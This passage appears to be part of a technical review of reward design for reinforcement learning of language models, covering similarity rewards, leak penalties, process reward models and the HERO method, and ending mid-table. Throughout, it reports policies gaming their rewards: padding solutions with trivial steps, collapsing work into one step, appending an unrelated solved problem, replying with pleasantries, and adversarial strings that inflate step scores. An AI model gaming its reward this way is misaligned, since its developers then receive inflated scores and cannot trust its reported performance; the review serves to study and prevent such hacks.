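Kansal and Jha conclude that path alignment works best together with a penalty for wrong answers. However, the penalty can hardly explain the 14-point gap between the combinations with and without it. The correctness reward with the penalty equals 1.1 · correct − 1. GRPO removes the −1 when it subtracts the group mean, so the penalty only raises the weight on correctness from 1 to 1.1. When correctness is the only reward, even that difference cancels, and those two runs did end within 0.1 points of each other. The two combinations may have differed in some other way, or results may vary widely between runs. If results do vary widely, the best combination's 2.7-point lead over correctness alone is also uncertain.

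The training compared only two responses per question, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference in reward. This makes errors in the soft scores more harmful. A high path score can also outweigh a wrong answer. For example, a right answer whose reasoning covers a tenth of the path, with a single matching word, earns 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22, while a wrong answer that covers the whole path earns −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

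Combining all four rewards lowered the score by more than 15 points compared with supervised training alone. Kansal and Jha report that the thinking-quality reward often led to reward hacking, with chains of reasoning that achieved nothing. The formula makes this easy because any numbered list with a few connecting words scores well, whatever its content. They also say Jaccard similarity encouraged the model to imitate the style of the reference. However, after supervised training they tested Jaccard similarity only in combination with the other three rewards, so how much it contributed to the drop is unknown.

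There is still good reason to expect matching facts to be harder to game than matching words. Jaccard similarity counts every shared word, so a model can raise it by copying the reference's stock phrases. Path alignment counts only the few words that name the path's entities, and the model has to work out any that appear in neither the question nor the options.

But the formula doesn't check whether the model links the entities correctly, because it ignores the relations between them, their order and any negation. Coverage is also a form of recall, so a response that named forty diseases would lose nothing for the irrelevant ones, much as RM-NLHF's judge could list false faults when its reward was recall. The repetition penalty wouldn't catch a list of different names. Jaccard similarity would penalize the irrelevant names, because every extra word enlarges its denominator. Kansal and Jha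 don't report any responses padded with irrelevant entities, so this remains a possible weakness.

### Similarity as a penalty

A developer can also penalize similarity to a text. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, subtracted points when a model's reasoning resembled phrases that only announce an answer. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on four-option questions from medical licensing exams. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer letter inside another.

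An earlier project, Med-RLVR, observed two hacks in this setting. The model either reveals the answer where the reasoning should be or puts its reasoning outside the tags. In an example of the first hack, a model answering a question about itchy, watery eyes wrote only that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment, and then gave the letter. Both hacks exploit a reward that depends on the final letter and don't involve a similarity score.

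The reward that Tarek and Beheshti designed against these hacks is

R = correctness − 0.5 · leak − 0.3 · structure

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 when the answer and the format are both wrong. The structure term is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

To calculate the leak term, a program embeds the text inside the reasoning tags and finds its cosine similarity to each of a set of phrases, such as "the correct answer is" and "the solution is B". If the highest similarity is above a threshold, it becomes the leak term. Otherwise, the term is 0. The reported tests used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. Without a threshold, every response would lose points, because ordinary reasoning about an exam question will always bear some resemblance to these phrases.

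A similarity of 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.4, whether or not the answer is right. Skipping the reasoning would therefore have to raise accuracy by more than 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. Because the program embeds the whole reasoning text, a bare announcement probably resembles the phrases far more than a long argument that ends in the same words. This protects genuine reasoning from the penalty, but a model could also hide a leak by padding it. Tarek and Beheshti don't report that either model learned to do this.

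The table shows the main results in percent. The models were trained on MedQA questions, so the MMLU-Pro health questions test whether the effect carries over to new material.

| Model | Accuracy, MedQA | Hacking, MedQA | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Hacking, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama, without penalties | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama, with penalties | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
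| Qwen, before training | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen, without penalties | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

With the penalties, Qwen's hacking rate was much lower on both MedQA and MMLU-Pro, and its accuracy did not fall. Llama's hacking rate fell on MedQA but rose slightly on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy also dropped. Each test used only 200 questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

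The hacking rate is also circular, because it applies the same phrase-similarity and word-limit checks as the reward's penalties. A breakdown suggests that almost all of the improvement came from the word limit rather than phrase similarity. With the penalties, the share of responses that broke the word limit fell from 13 to 2 percent, while the share that leaked the answer fell from at most 1 percent to 0.

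Fifteen people also compared responses from the trained Llama model and the original one, and chose the trained model's more than five times as often as the original's. This evidence doesn't depend on the detector, but it reflects all of the training, not just the penalties.

### When raising the score doesn't improve the text

A similarity score can fail as a reward even when the model doesn't hack it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested BERTScore on a task where the ideal output is the reference itself. The paper's model tries to reconstruct a short text from the activations that the text produced in a language model. It wrote eight candidates for each text, and a scoring method picked a better and a worse one. Training on these pairs made the better candidates more likely and the worse ones less likely.

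For evaluation, a second language model used each reconstruction to answer one question about the gist of the original and one about a detail. A judge graded the answers against the original text. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the first column gives the score used to pick the training pairs.

| Training pairs chosen by | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs (supervised training only) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
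| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly lowered the other two scores, though the declines are small enough to be due to chance. BERTScore didn't rise, so the problem was a weak training signal rather than reward hacking.

Training on gist or detail raised both scores while BERTScore fell. A developer who used BERTScore to monitor training would have rejected the better models. Part of the gain may reflect bias in the judge, which also supplied the gist and detail rewards. But training on detail also improved the answers to gist questions, which that reward didn't include. Reconstructing a text is a different task from explaining an answer, so the result is a reason for caution about using BERTScore in rationale rewards, but it doesn't measure how BERTScore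 performs there.

Embedding measures handle names particularly poorly. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) scores a response by having a language model guess the instruction that led to it, then measuring how similar the guess is to the real instruction. The paper compares several similarity measures by how often the best of four responses received the highest score, where chance is 25 percent. Word-level F1 reached 37.4 percent, BERTScore 36.1, ROUGE-L 35.2 and the cosine similarity of RoBERTa embeddings 27.7.

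Wang and colleagues suggest that instructions often depend on exact names, which embeddings blur. Their example is "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have a high embedding similarity although they are different places. Word overlap distinguishes the two names because they share no words, but this advantage probably shrinks as texts get longer. Replacing "New York City" changes 30 percent of the words in a ten-word instruction, but only 2 percent in a 150-word rationale.

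### A rationale with one word missing

Negation is a problem for both word-overlap and embedding scores. Suppose the reference rationale for an exam question is "The potassium level is high, so the patient should not receive spironolactone, which would raise it further." One response repeats this sentence but omits "not", which turns a warning into a dangerous recommendation. Another response paraphrases it accurately: "Spironolactone is unsafe here because it would increase an already raised potassium."

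| Response | Word F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference without "not" | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

A missing word lowers F1 less in a longer text. Leaving one "not" out of a 100-word rationale still gives an F1 of 0.995. Path alignment would also miss the error, because both versions of the sentence mention potassium and spironolactone.

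Embedding similarity may not detect the missing word either. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests two edits to a long sentence about grants using SONAR, a sentence-embedding model. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. No similarity threshold could accept the harmless change and reject the negation. Subtracting a baseline wouldn't help much, since a negation that barely moves the embedding also barely changes its similarity to anything else.

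This single pair of sentences shows that the error can happen, but not how common it is. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests a more general cause, noting that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

The training experiments above include no reports of a policy learning to exploit negation, and the scores don't directly reward it, because the correct sentence still scores slightly higher than the one without "not". The greater risk is that training discourages the accurate paraphrase. If a GRPO group consisted of that paraphrase and the sentence without "not", both with the right answer selected, any of the three overlap measures would give the dangerous rationale an advantage of +1 and the accurate one −1, however small the weight on similarity.

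## Step-by-step scores added to a verdict on the solution

A process reward model grades a solution step by step and, unlike a similarity score, needs no reference text. Given the question and the solution so far, it estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Most of the research is on mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps.

The model that scores the steps learns from solutions with a label on each step. Human labels are expensive, and PRM800K, the most widely used collection, has 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from each step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses eight attempts per step and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. A step that contributes nothing can therefore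 still be labelled correct.

### Padding and stopping early

To use step scores as a reward, a developer has to combine them into a single number. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the second contains an error. The table compares this solution with the same solution followed by ten trivial steps that each score 0.95, and with a single harmless sentence that scores 0.95 but solves nothing.

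| Rule | Original solution | Ten trivial steps added | One harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 11.50 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Padding a solution raises the sum, the average and the last-step score. It doesn't raise the product or the minimum, but both are higher for a single harmless sentence than for a real attempt that contains a mistake. A separate reward for correctness weakens the incentive to write only that sentence, except on questions that the policy almost never solves.

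Training on correctness alone creates much less pressure to lengthen responses. *Cliff* (2026) shows that with this reward, GRPO lengthens responses only if the correct ones are longer on average than the wrong ones.

Gao, Xu and colleagues added the sum of the step scores to an exact checker's verdict. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using PPO, with a weight of 5 on a correct answer and 1 on each step score. With these weights, six trivial steps scoring 0.95 each add up to 5.7, more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them just a word or an emoji. One response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence scored 146.42. The filler steps shown scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but no score was negative, so any extra step raised the total.

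Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.90 percent before training to 30.58 percent after training with the checker alone. With the summed step scores, it fell to 11.16 percent after one pass through the data and then fell further.

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two repairs:

- **Clip** replaces each score with min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose points, so adding a step never helps.
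- **Delta** subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score and drops the last step's score. With scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the steps earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow.

Using both repairs prevented the damage and gave 31.44 percent, but the step scores added less than one point to what the checker achieved alone. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that run computer commands. Its rules for individual steps only subtract points, for example when an agent runs the same command three times in a row.

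### Step inflation under an averaged score

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used no known answers in *ScalePRM*. Their process reward model is a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes a justification for each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They trained it on labels from a larger model, which checked every solution 16 times, and the majority result for each step became its label. The verdict is therefore a model's judgment and not a selection signal.

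One of the rewards they tried for training a 7-billion-parameter policy was

R = 0.4 · (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict

The verdict is 1 or 0, and a response in an invalid format gets no reward. Suppose the reward model gives all four solutions in a group a verdict of 0. Each contains the same five good steps and five faulty ones, and they differ only in how many trivial correct steps the policy added.

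| Trivial steps added | Share marked correct | First term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 0.200 | −1.52 |
| 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 0.267 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0.300 | +0.51 |
| 20 | 25/30 = 0.83 | 0.333 | +1.18 |

The first term can't exceed 0.4, so padding never raises a rejected solution's reward above an accepted one's. But when every solution in a group gets the same verdict, GRPO ranks them by padding alone, and the weight of 0.4 cancels.

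During training, the reward and the number of steps rose together. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a problem about number bases, which the policy solved in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. The longer one spreads simple conversions over several steps and wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16. If the reward model detected the error, one faulty step would lower the reward by 0.010 in a 39-step solution, compared with 0.021 in a 19-step one. Rahman and colleagues compared four rewards, and this one produced the lowest accuracy.

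Another version, Selective Advantage, doesn't add step scores to the reward. It computes an advantage from the verdict, then reinforces steps marked correct if the advantage is positive and discourages steps marked incorrect if it is negative. A trivial step marked correct can therefore be reinforced but never discouraged, and without a penalty on steps, solutions grew even more in length. The reward model also judged the longer solutions poorly and marked few of their steps incorrect.

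An exact checker doesn't remove the incentive to pad responses. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added the average step score, with a weight of 0.8, to the checker's score for the answer. Responses became long and repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.3 percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9 percent when trained with the checker alone. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 15.7 and 23.6 percent.

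### Collapse to a single step

Rahman and colleagues saw the opposite failure with a scheme from earlier work:

advantage = 0.8 · verdict advantage + 0.2 · step advantage

In a solution with K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each incorrect step earns −1/K. The scheme standardises these rewards across all steps of all solutions in the group. A step's advantage is its own standardised reward plus those of all later steps in the solution.

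Dividing by K gives every flawless solution a total reward of 1, whatever its length, but the standardisation then makes the advantage depend on length. Suppose one flawless solution has ten steps and another is written as a single block. The average of the eleven step rewards is 0.18, and the scheme subtracts it ten times from the long solution but only once from the short one. The single block gets a step advantage of +3.16, while the opening step of the long solution gets −3.16.

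The policy learned to put whole solutions inside one step tag. The reward model still tried to divide the block into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for a positive step reward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found the same collapse and traced it to the same cause, an average subtracted once per step. Subtracting it per token, with a fixed maximum length as the divisor, avoided the problem.

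### Appending a problem that is already solved

The third exploit that Rahman and colleagues found needs no step scores. When the reward was the reward model's verdict without format checks, the policy learned to attempt the given problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one response, it answered a question about a walk with 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a matrix by a number. The reward model judged the matrix problem and gave the response full marks.

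With both versions of the process reward model, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. An exact checker would have rejected both 2.5 and the matrix, because neither is 204.

A format check stopped this by setting the reward to 0 unless the output has exactly one answer tag, one boxed answer and no text after it. Step inflation under the 0.4/0.6 reward can be fixed more simply, by leaving out the share of correct steps and keeping only the verdict.

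The best-known result from this work comes from that simpler reward, the verdict with format checks. Training with it reached an average accuracy of 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for training on ground-truth answers. Some of these benchmarks are small, but the gap is similar when accuracy is averaged over sixteen responses per problem, at 45.2 and 41.4 percent. These results are good evidence for using a model's verdict as a reward, but not for adding step scores to it.

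The step marks may still be useful for deciding which parts of a solution to update. On three of the benchmarks, Selective Advantage scored 44.0 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for the verdict alone. The 0.8/0.2 blend scored 41.2 percent, about the same as the verdict alone.

It isn't clear why a model's verdict worked better as a reward than a check against the true answers. A model that reads the reasoning can reject a lucky guess, which an answer checker can't. However, a second reward model that marked the steps without writing justifications reached only 44.1 percent, even though it was slightly better at finding the first error in a fixed set of solutions (an F1 of 67.5, compared with 65.7). As with the judges of paired responses, accuracy on existing text was a poor guide to how well a model would work as a reward.

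### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues argue that the main problem is adding up step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards, which they call sum-form credit. They propose min-form credit instead, in which the worst step and every step before it receive the lowest score in the solution, and later steps receive nothing.

Their process reward model gives negative scores to faulty steps. For example, a solution might consist of a sensible plan (+0.9), a wrong calculation (−0.6) and a conclusion (+0.2).

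| Step | Score | Sum-form credit | Min-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.2 = +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Conclusion | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

If we ignore the baseline that training subtracts, sum-form credit makes the plan more likely and the calculation less likely. Over many problems, this teaches the policy to plan and never calculate, as Cheng and colleagues observed. In one case, the policy listed seven things to do with a trigonometric expression, such as applying known identities, but never put in a number. Min-form credit discourages both the plan and the calculation, much as a checker would after a wrong answer.

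In practice they use a smooth approximation that multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1). In the example, the wrong calculation gets more than 99.9 percent of the weight.

With sum-form credit, training collapsed at step 25, even in a run that also rewarded correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. Min-form credit was stable for more than 200 steps and matched training on known answers. The best results came from adding a reward for correct answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

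| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Known answers for all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, min-form | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, and known answers for a tenth | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The 53.3 percent average is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over the model trained on known answers come from one benchmark. On that benchmark, a small set of competition problems called AMC23, the two models scored 82.5 and 60.0 percent. All the figures are also for the best saved version of each model. Still, the combination came first on all three models, so the known answers probably helped.

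They also prevented a hack that min-form credit by itself only delayed. In the run without known answers, from about step 270, the step scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A response with no faulty step has a high minimum, as the harmless sentence did in the first table. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a pleasantry can't depend on whether a solution follows.

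### Repetition that the checker accepts

Checking responses against known answers did not prevent every collapse. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues again rewarded correct answers but doubled the step scores. Until step 360, the long and highly repetitive responses were all wrong. At step 361, some of them reached the right answer and the checker accepted them. By step 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed.

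The checker judged those answers correctly, but rewarding a correct response reinforces everything in it, including the repetition. The process reward model could have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained no such text. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the accepted responses. The doubled step scores may also have contributed, and a single run isn't enough to rule that out.

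They tried giving no reward to repetitive responses, which they detected by matching identical stretches of text. The policy then learned to repeat itself in different words.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) addresses a related problem in question answering, where a process reward model checks whether each sentence is faithful to a source text. The policy learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information, so the paper penalizes any correct sentence that is too similar to an earlier one. The penalty uses only the closest match, because summing the similarity to every earlier sentence would punish long reasoning that returns to the same subject for good reasons. A similarity measure might catch rewording that a search for identical text misses, but it could also penalize a useful correction that closely resembles the step it corrects.

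### How exploitable the scores are

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available process reward models in three ways, starting with edits to existing solutions. Rephrasing hardly changed the scores, which is the desired result. But inserting a false assumption lowered the average score from Skywork-7B by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the question lowered the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by only 0.07.

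They then searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens, mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the Skywork 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions that the search had not used. The same method raised Skywork-7B's score only from 0.32 to 0.38 and lowered the Qwen model's score. Skywork's models use the last step's score, while the Qwen model uses the lowest step score, which extra text can't easily raise.

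The minimum gave no protection in the third test, reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with step scores as the only reward. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every response was the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

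With Skywork's smaller model, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy answer new problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the rephrased solutions. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so style accounts for 43 percent of it. The rest remained after rephrasing, but with accuracy this low it can hardly reflect much better reasoning.

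The experiment shows that step scores can approach their maximum while the policy solves almost nothing. It doesn't show that the step scores destroyed an ability the policy had, because a policy this small can barely solve AIME problems and its accuracy might have stayed near zero under any reward.

### Using step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only on questions where a checker gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Training uses correctness alone when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and step scores alone when every answer is wrong. This reverses the gates in earlier sections, which give a soft score only to right answers. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced no correct response to 45.6 percent of the MATH training questions.

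When every solution in a group is wrong, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores, standardised over every step in the group. The table gives the policy's average accuracy over six benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Correctness only, Dr.GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, no checker | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
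| VeriGate's step scores, no checker | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The restriction clearly prevents harm, since it raised accuracy by 6 points with VeriGate's step scores and by 17 points with the product. The evidence that step scores add anything to correctness is much weaker. Dr.GRPO, which uses none, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate, and about two thirds of VeriGate's gain over GRPO comes from one benchmark, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average rose from 42.0 to 43.6 percent. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20 and 12 percent, but these are averages of relative gains. One of those gains, 50 percent on AIME, is a rise from 6.67 to 10.00 percent, or one extra problem solved.

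They also tried adding a weighted correctness reward to each step score on every question. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 did not consistently improve results.

VeriGate still adds up step scores, so it may encourage padding in groups where every solution is wrong. If a group consists of two wrong solutions, one with two steps and one with four, and every step scores 0.5, the first step of the shorter solution gets an advantage of −0.16 and the first step of the longer one gets +1.72. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the accumulated scores in a group shift or stretch by the same amount. That result doesn't cover padding, which raises the accumulated scores of longer solutions more than those of shorter ones.

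Ye and colleagues base the reward on correctness alone and use step scores only to choose which responses to train on. Their method generates more responses than it needs. Among the correct ones, it keeps those with the highest average step scores, and it discards any written as a single step or with too many steps.

The 7-billion-parameter model that had scored 47.3 percent with the added step scores reached 51.7 percent with this selection, compared with 49.9 percent with the checker alone. The filter is fairly weak. Before training, 26 percent of the model's correct responses contained flawed reasoning, according to a Claude model. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50 percent.

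## An exact answer checker combined with a learned quality score

Step scores helped most, or did least harm, where a checker limited their influence. Tao and colleagues use a checker to limit a single score for the whole solution. Their method, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), sorts responses into right and wrong with a checker, then ranks them within each group with the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. HERO did better than the checker or the reward model alone, while plain weighted sums of the two signals did no better than the checker alone.

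### Strict checkers and a lenient reward model

The table shows the full results, in percent, of Tao and colleagues' test on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems. About half of the responses were correct. Two of the checkers are part of verl, a training library.

| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Math-Verify (separate library) | 38.6 | 1.6 |
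| math_verify (verl) | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| general-verifier (a language model) | 49.5 | 6.3 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 1 | 91.7 | 46.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 3 | 84.2 | 33.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 5 | 73.8 | 23.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 7 | 62.4 | 18.1 |

AceMath scores responses without access to the stored answer. With a threshold of 5, it accepted more of the right answers than the best checker did, but it also accepted almost a quarter of the wrong ones.

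The checkers would probably miss fewer right answers on ordinary problems, because half of these 250 came from problems whose answers have complicated formats that checkers tend to reject. In one case the answer was a set of ten integers, and the separate Math-Verify library rejected a response that gave all ten but put them in two boxes instead of one.

### Collapse under the reward model alone

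Tao and colleagues tested training without a checker, using AceMath's score as the only reward, on several sets of problems. On the "hard-to-verify" set, the mean reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 training steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100 and nearly zero at step 150. On an even mixture of easy and hard-to-verify problems, accuracy reached about 80 percent at step 100 and then fell to nearly zero, while the reward kept climbing past 35.

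Training did not collapse on two sets of easy-to-verify problems. The reward grew more slowly, and accuracy settled at about 75 to 80 percent. Tao and colleagues point out that AceMath was trained on problems with checkable answers, so its scores may be less reliable on other kinds of problems.

The difficulty of the problems may have caused the collapse as much as awkward answer formats did. To build the sets, they had a model solve 40,000 problems, then took 2,000 whose solutions passed the checker as easy to verify and 2,000 whose solutions failed as hard to verify. A solution can fail because the checker can't parse the answer or because the answer is wrong, so the second set probably contains many problems that are simply difficult.

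### Weighted sums of the two signals

The obvious remedy is to add the checker's result to the reward. The next table compares three weighted sums with each signal alone and with HERO. The policy is Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on the easy-to-verify problems after brief supervised training. The middle column shows its average accuracy on four benchmarks with checkable answers. For HardVerify-Math, the set of 250 problems above, the language model GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with the stored ones.

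| Reward | Four checkable benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| 0.1 checker + 0.9 reward model | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| 0.5 checker + 0.5 reward model | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.9 checker + 0.1 reward model | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Training on a weighted sum of the checker and the quality score worked no better than training on the checker alone, but it did not ruin the policy the way an added brevity reward did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Strangely, the sum with the most weight on the checker did worst on the benchmarks with checkable answers.

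The scale of the scores may be part of the reason. AceMath's scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1, and Tao and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled them before adding. With raw scores and weights of 0.9 on the checker and 0.1 on AceMath, a wrong answer outranks a right one whenever its AceMath score is more than 9 points higher. With equal weights, the score only has to be more than 1 point higher.

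### Stratified normalisation

HERO keeps right and wrong answers apart by rescaling the scores separately for each verdict, which Tao and colleagues call stratified normalisation. For each response, let

s = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where the lowest and highest are taken over the responses in the group with the same verdict. The reward is then

- −α + 2α · s if the checker rejects the answer,
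- (1 − β) + 2β · s if the checker accepts it.

On easy-to-verify problems, α and β were both 0.05. Rejected answers therefore receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges don't overlap as long as α + β is below 1.

Suppose a group has one right answer, A, and three wrong ones. The table compares HERO with an equally weighted sum of the verdict and the raw score.

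| Response | Answer | AceMath score | Advantage, equal sum | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2 | −0.51 | 0.95 | +1.73 |
| B | wrong | 9 | +1.52 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| C | wrong | 5 | +0.17 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| D | wrong | 1 | −1.18 | −0.05 | −0.70 |

The equal sum discourages the only right answer and reinforces B. HERO reinforces A and discourages the others, B least of all. (A gets 0.95 because it is the only accepted answer. With nothing to compare it to, s is 0, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

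HERO also gives graded scores to answers the checker marks wrong, so it is not a gate. This partly makes up for a checker that rejects right answers. If a group contains one right response and the checker rejects them all, a good reward model will rank the right one highest and training will reinforce it. But if the checker accepts any other response in the group, the wrongly rejected one can't outrank it.

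The rescaling also loses information about how far apart AceMath's scores are. When a group contains exactly two wrong answers, one gets −0.05 and the other 0.05, whether their scores differ by 10 points or by 0.01.

### Does the narrow band limit the soft score?

Tao and colleagues chose narrow bands so that the checker would be the main training signal and the reward model only a supplement. The bands achieve this in groups with both right and wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, the result depends on whether training divides by the standard deviation, because dividing cancels the width of the band just as it cancels a small weight.

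Suppose A is also wrong and the four scores stay the same. The HERO rewards are then −0.0375, 0.05, 0 and −0.05. If training subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, B's advantage is +1.53, nearly as large as the +1.73 A got when it was the only right answer. If training only subtracts the mean, B gets +0.06, while A got +0.71 when it was right, about twelve times as much.

The paper doesn't say which version Tao and colleagues used. They trained with GRPO in the verl library, and verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* says that developers have to switch the division off to get Dr.GRPO. The published settings don't list this change, so they probably kept the division.

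One of their own results is hard to square with that. HERO multiplies all rewards in a group by a weight that depends on how much AceMath's scores vary within the group:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k · (σ − σ_mean)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores and σ_mean is its running average over earlier groups. The idea is that a wide spread marks a prompt with more to teach. With limits of 0.5 and 2 and k = 5, a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. One with a spread 0.4 above average gets 1.82, and one with a spread 0.4 below average gets 0.68. (An appendix gives different settings, with limits of 0.4 and 3 and k = 6.)

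Every response in a group has the same weight, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight, which should then have almost no effect. Yet Tao and colleagues report that weighting raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 percent on the checkable benchmarks and from 69.4 to 73.2 percent on HardVerify-Math. They may have turned off the division, or applied the weight to the advantages instead of the rewards. The gain could also be chance, since 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math is only about ten problems.

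The width of the bands also mattered, which is consistent with either version. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the checkable benchmarks first and HardVerify-Math second.

| α | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.0 / 73.2 | 56.4 / 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 60.3 / 69.8 | 58.8 / 71.4 |
| 0.2 | 59.4 / 68.6 | 58.1 / 69.6 |

Even with the division, wider bands change the advantages in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If α and β are both 0.2 in the first example, B's advantage rises from −0.45 to 0, so training no longer discourages B.

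The main results use the best width for each training set, apparently chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure success. With α at 0.2, HERO's lead over the checker on the checkable benchmarks shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.1.

### How much HERO improved accuracy

The full comparison covers two policies and three training sets. The "hard tests" are HardVerify-Math and about 750 textbook problems whose answers the checker handles badly. All figures are average accuracies in percent.

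| Training set and reward | Qwen3-4B, checkable | Qwen3-4B, hard tests | OctoThinker-8B, checkable | OctoThinker-8B, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
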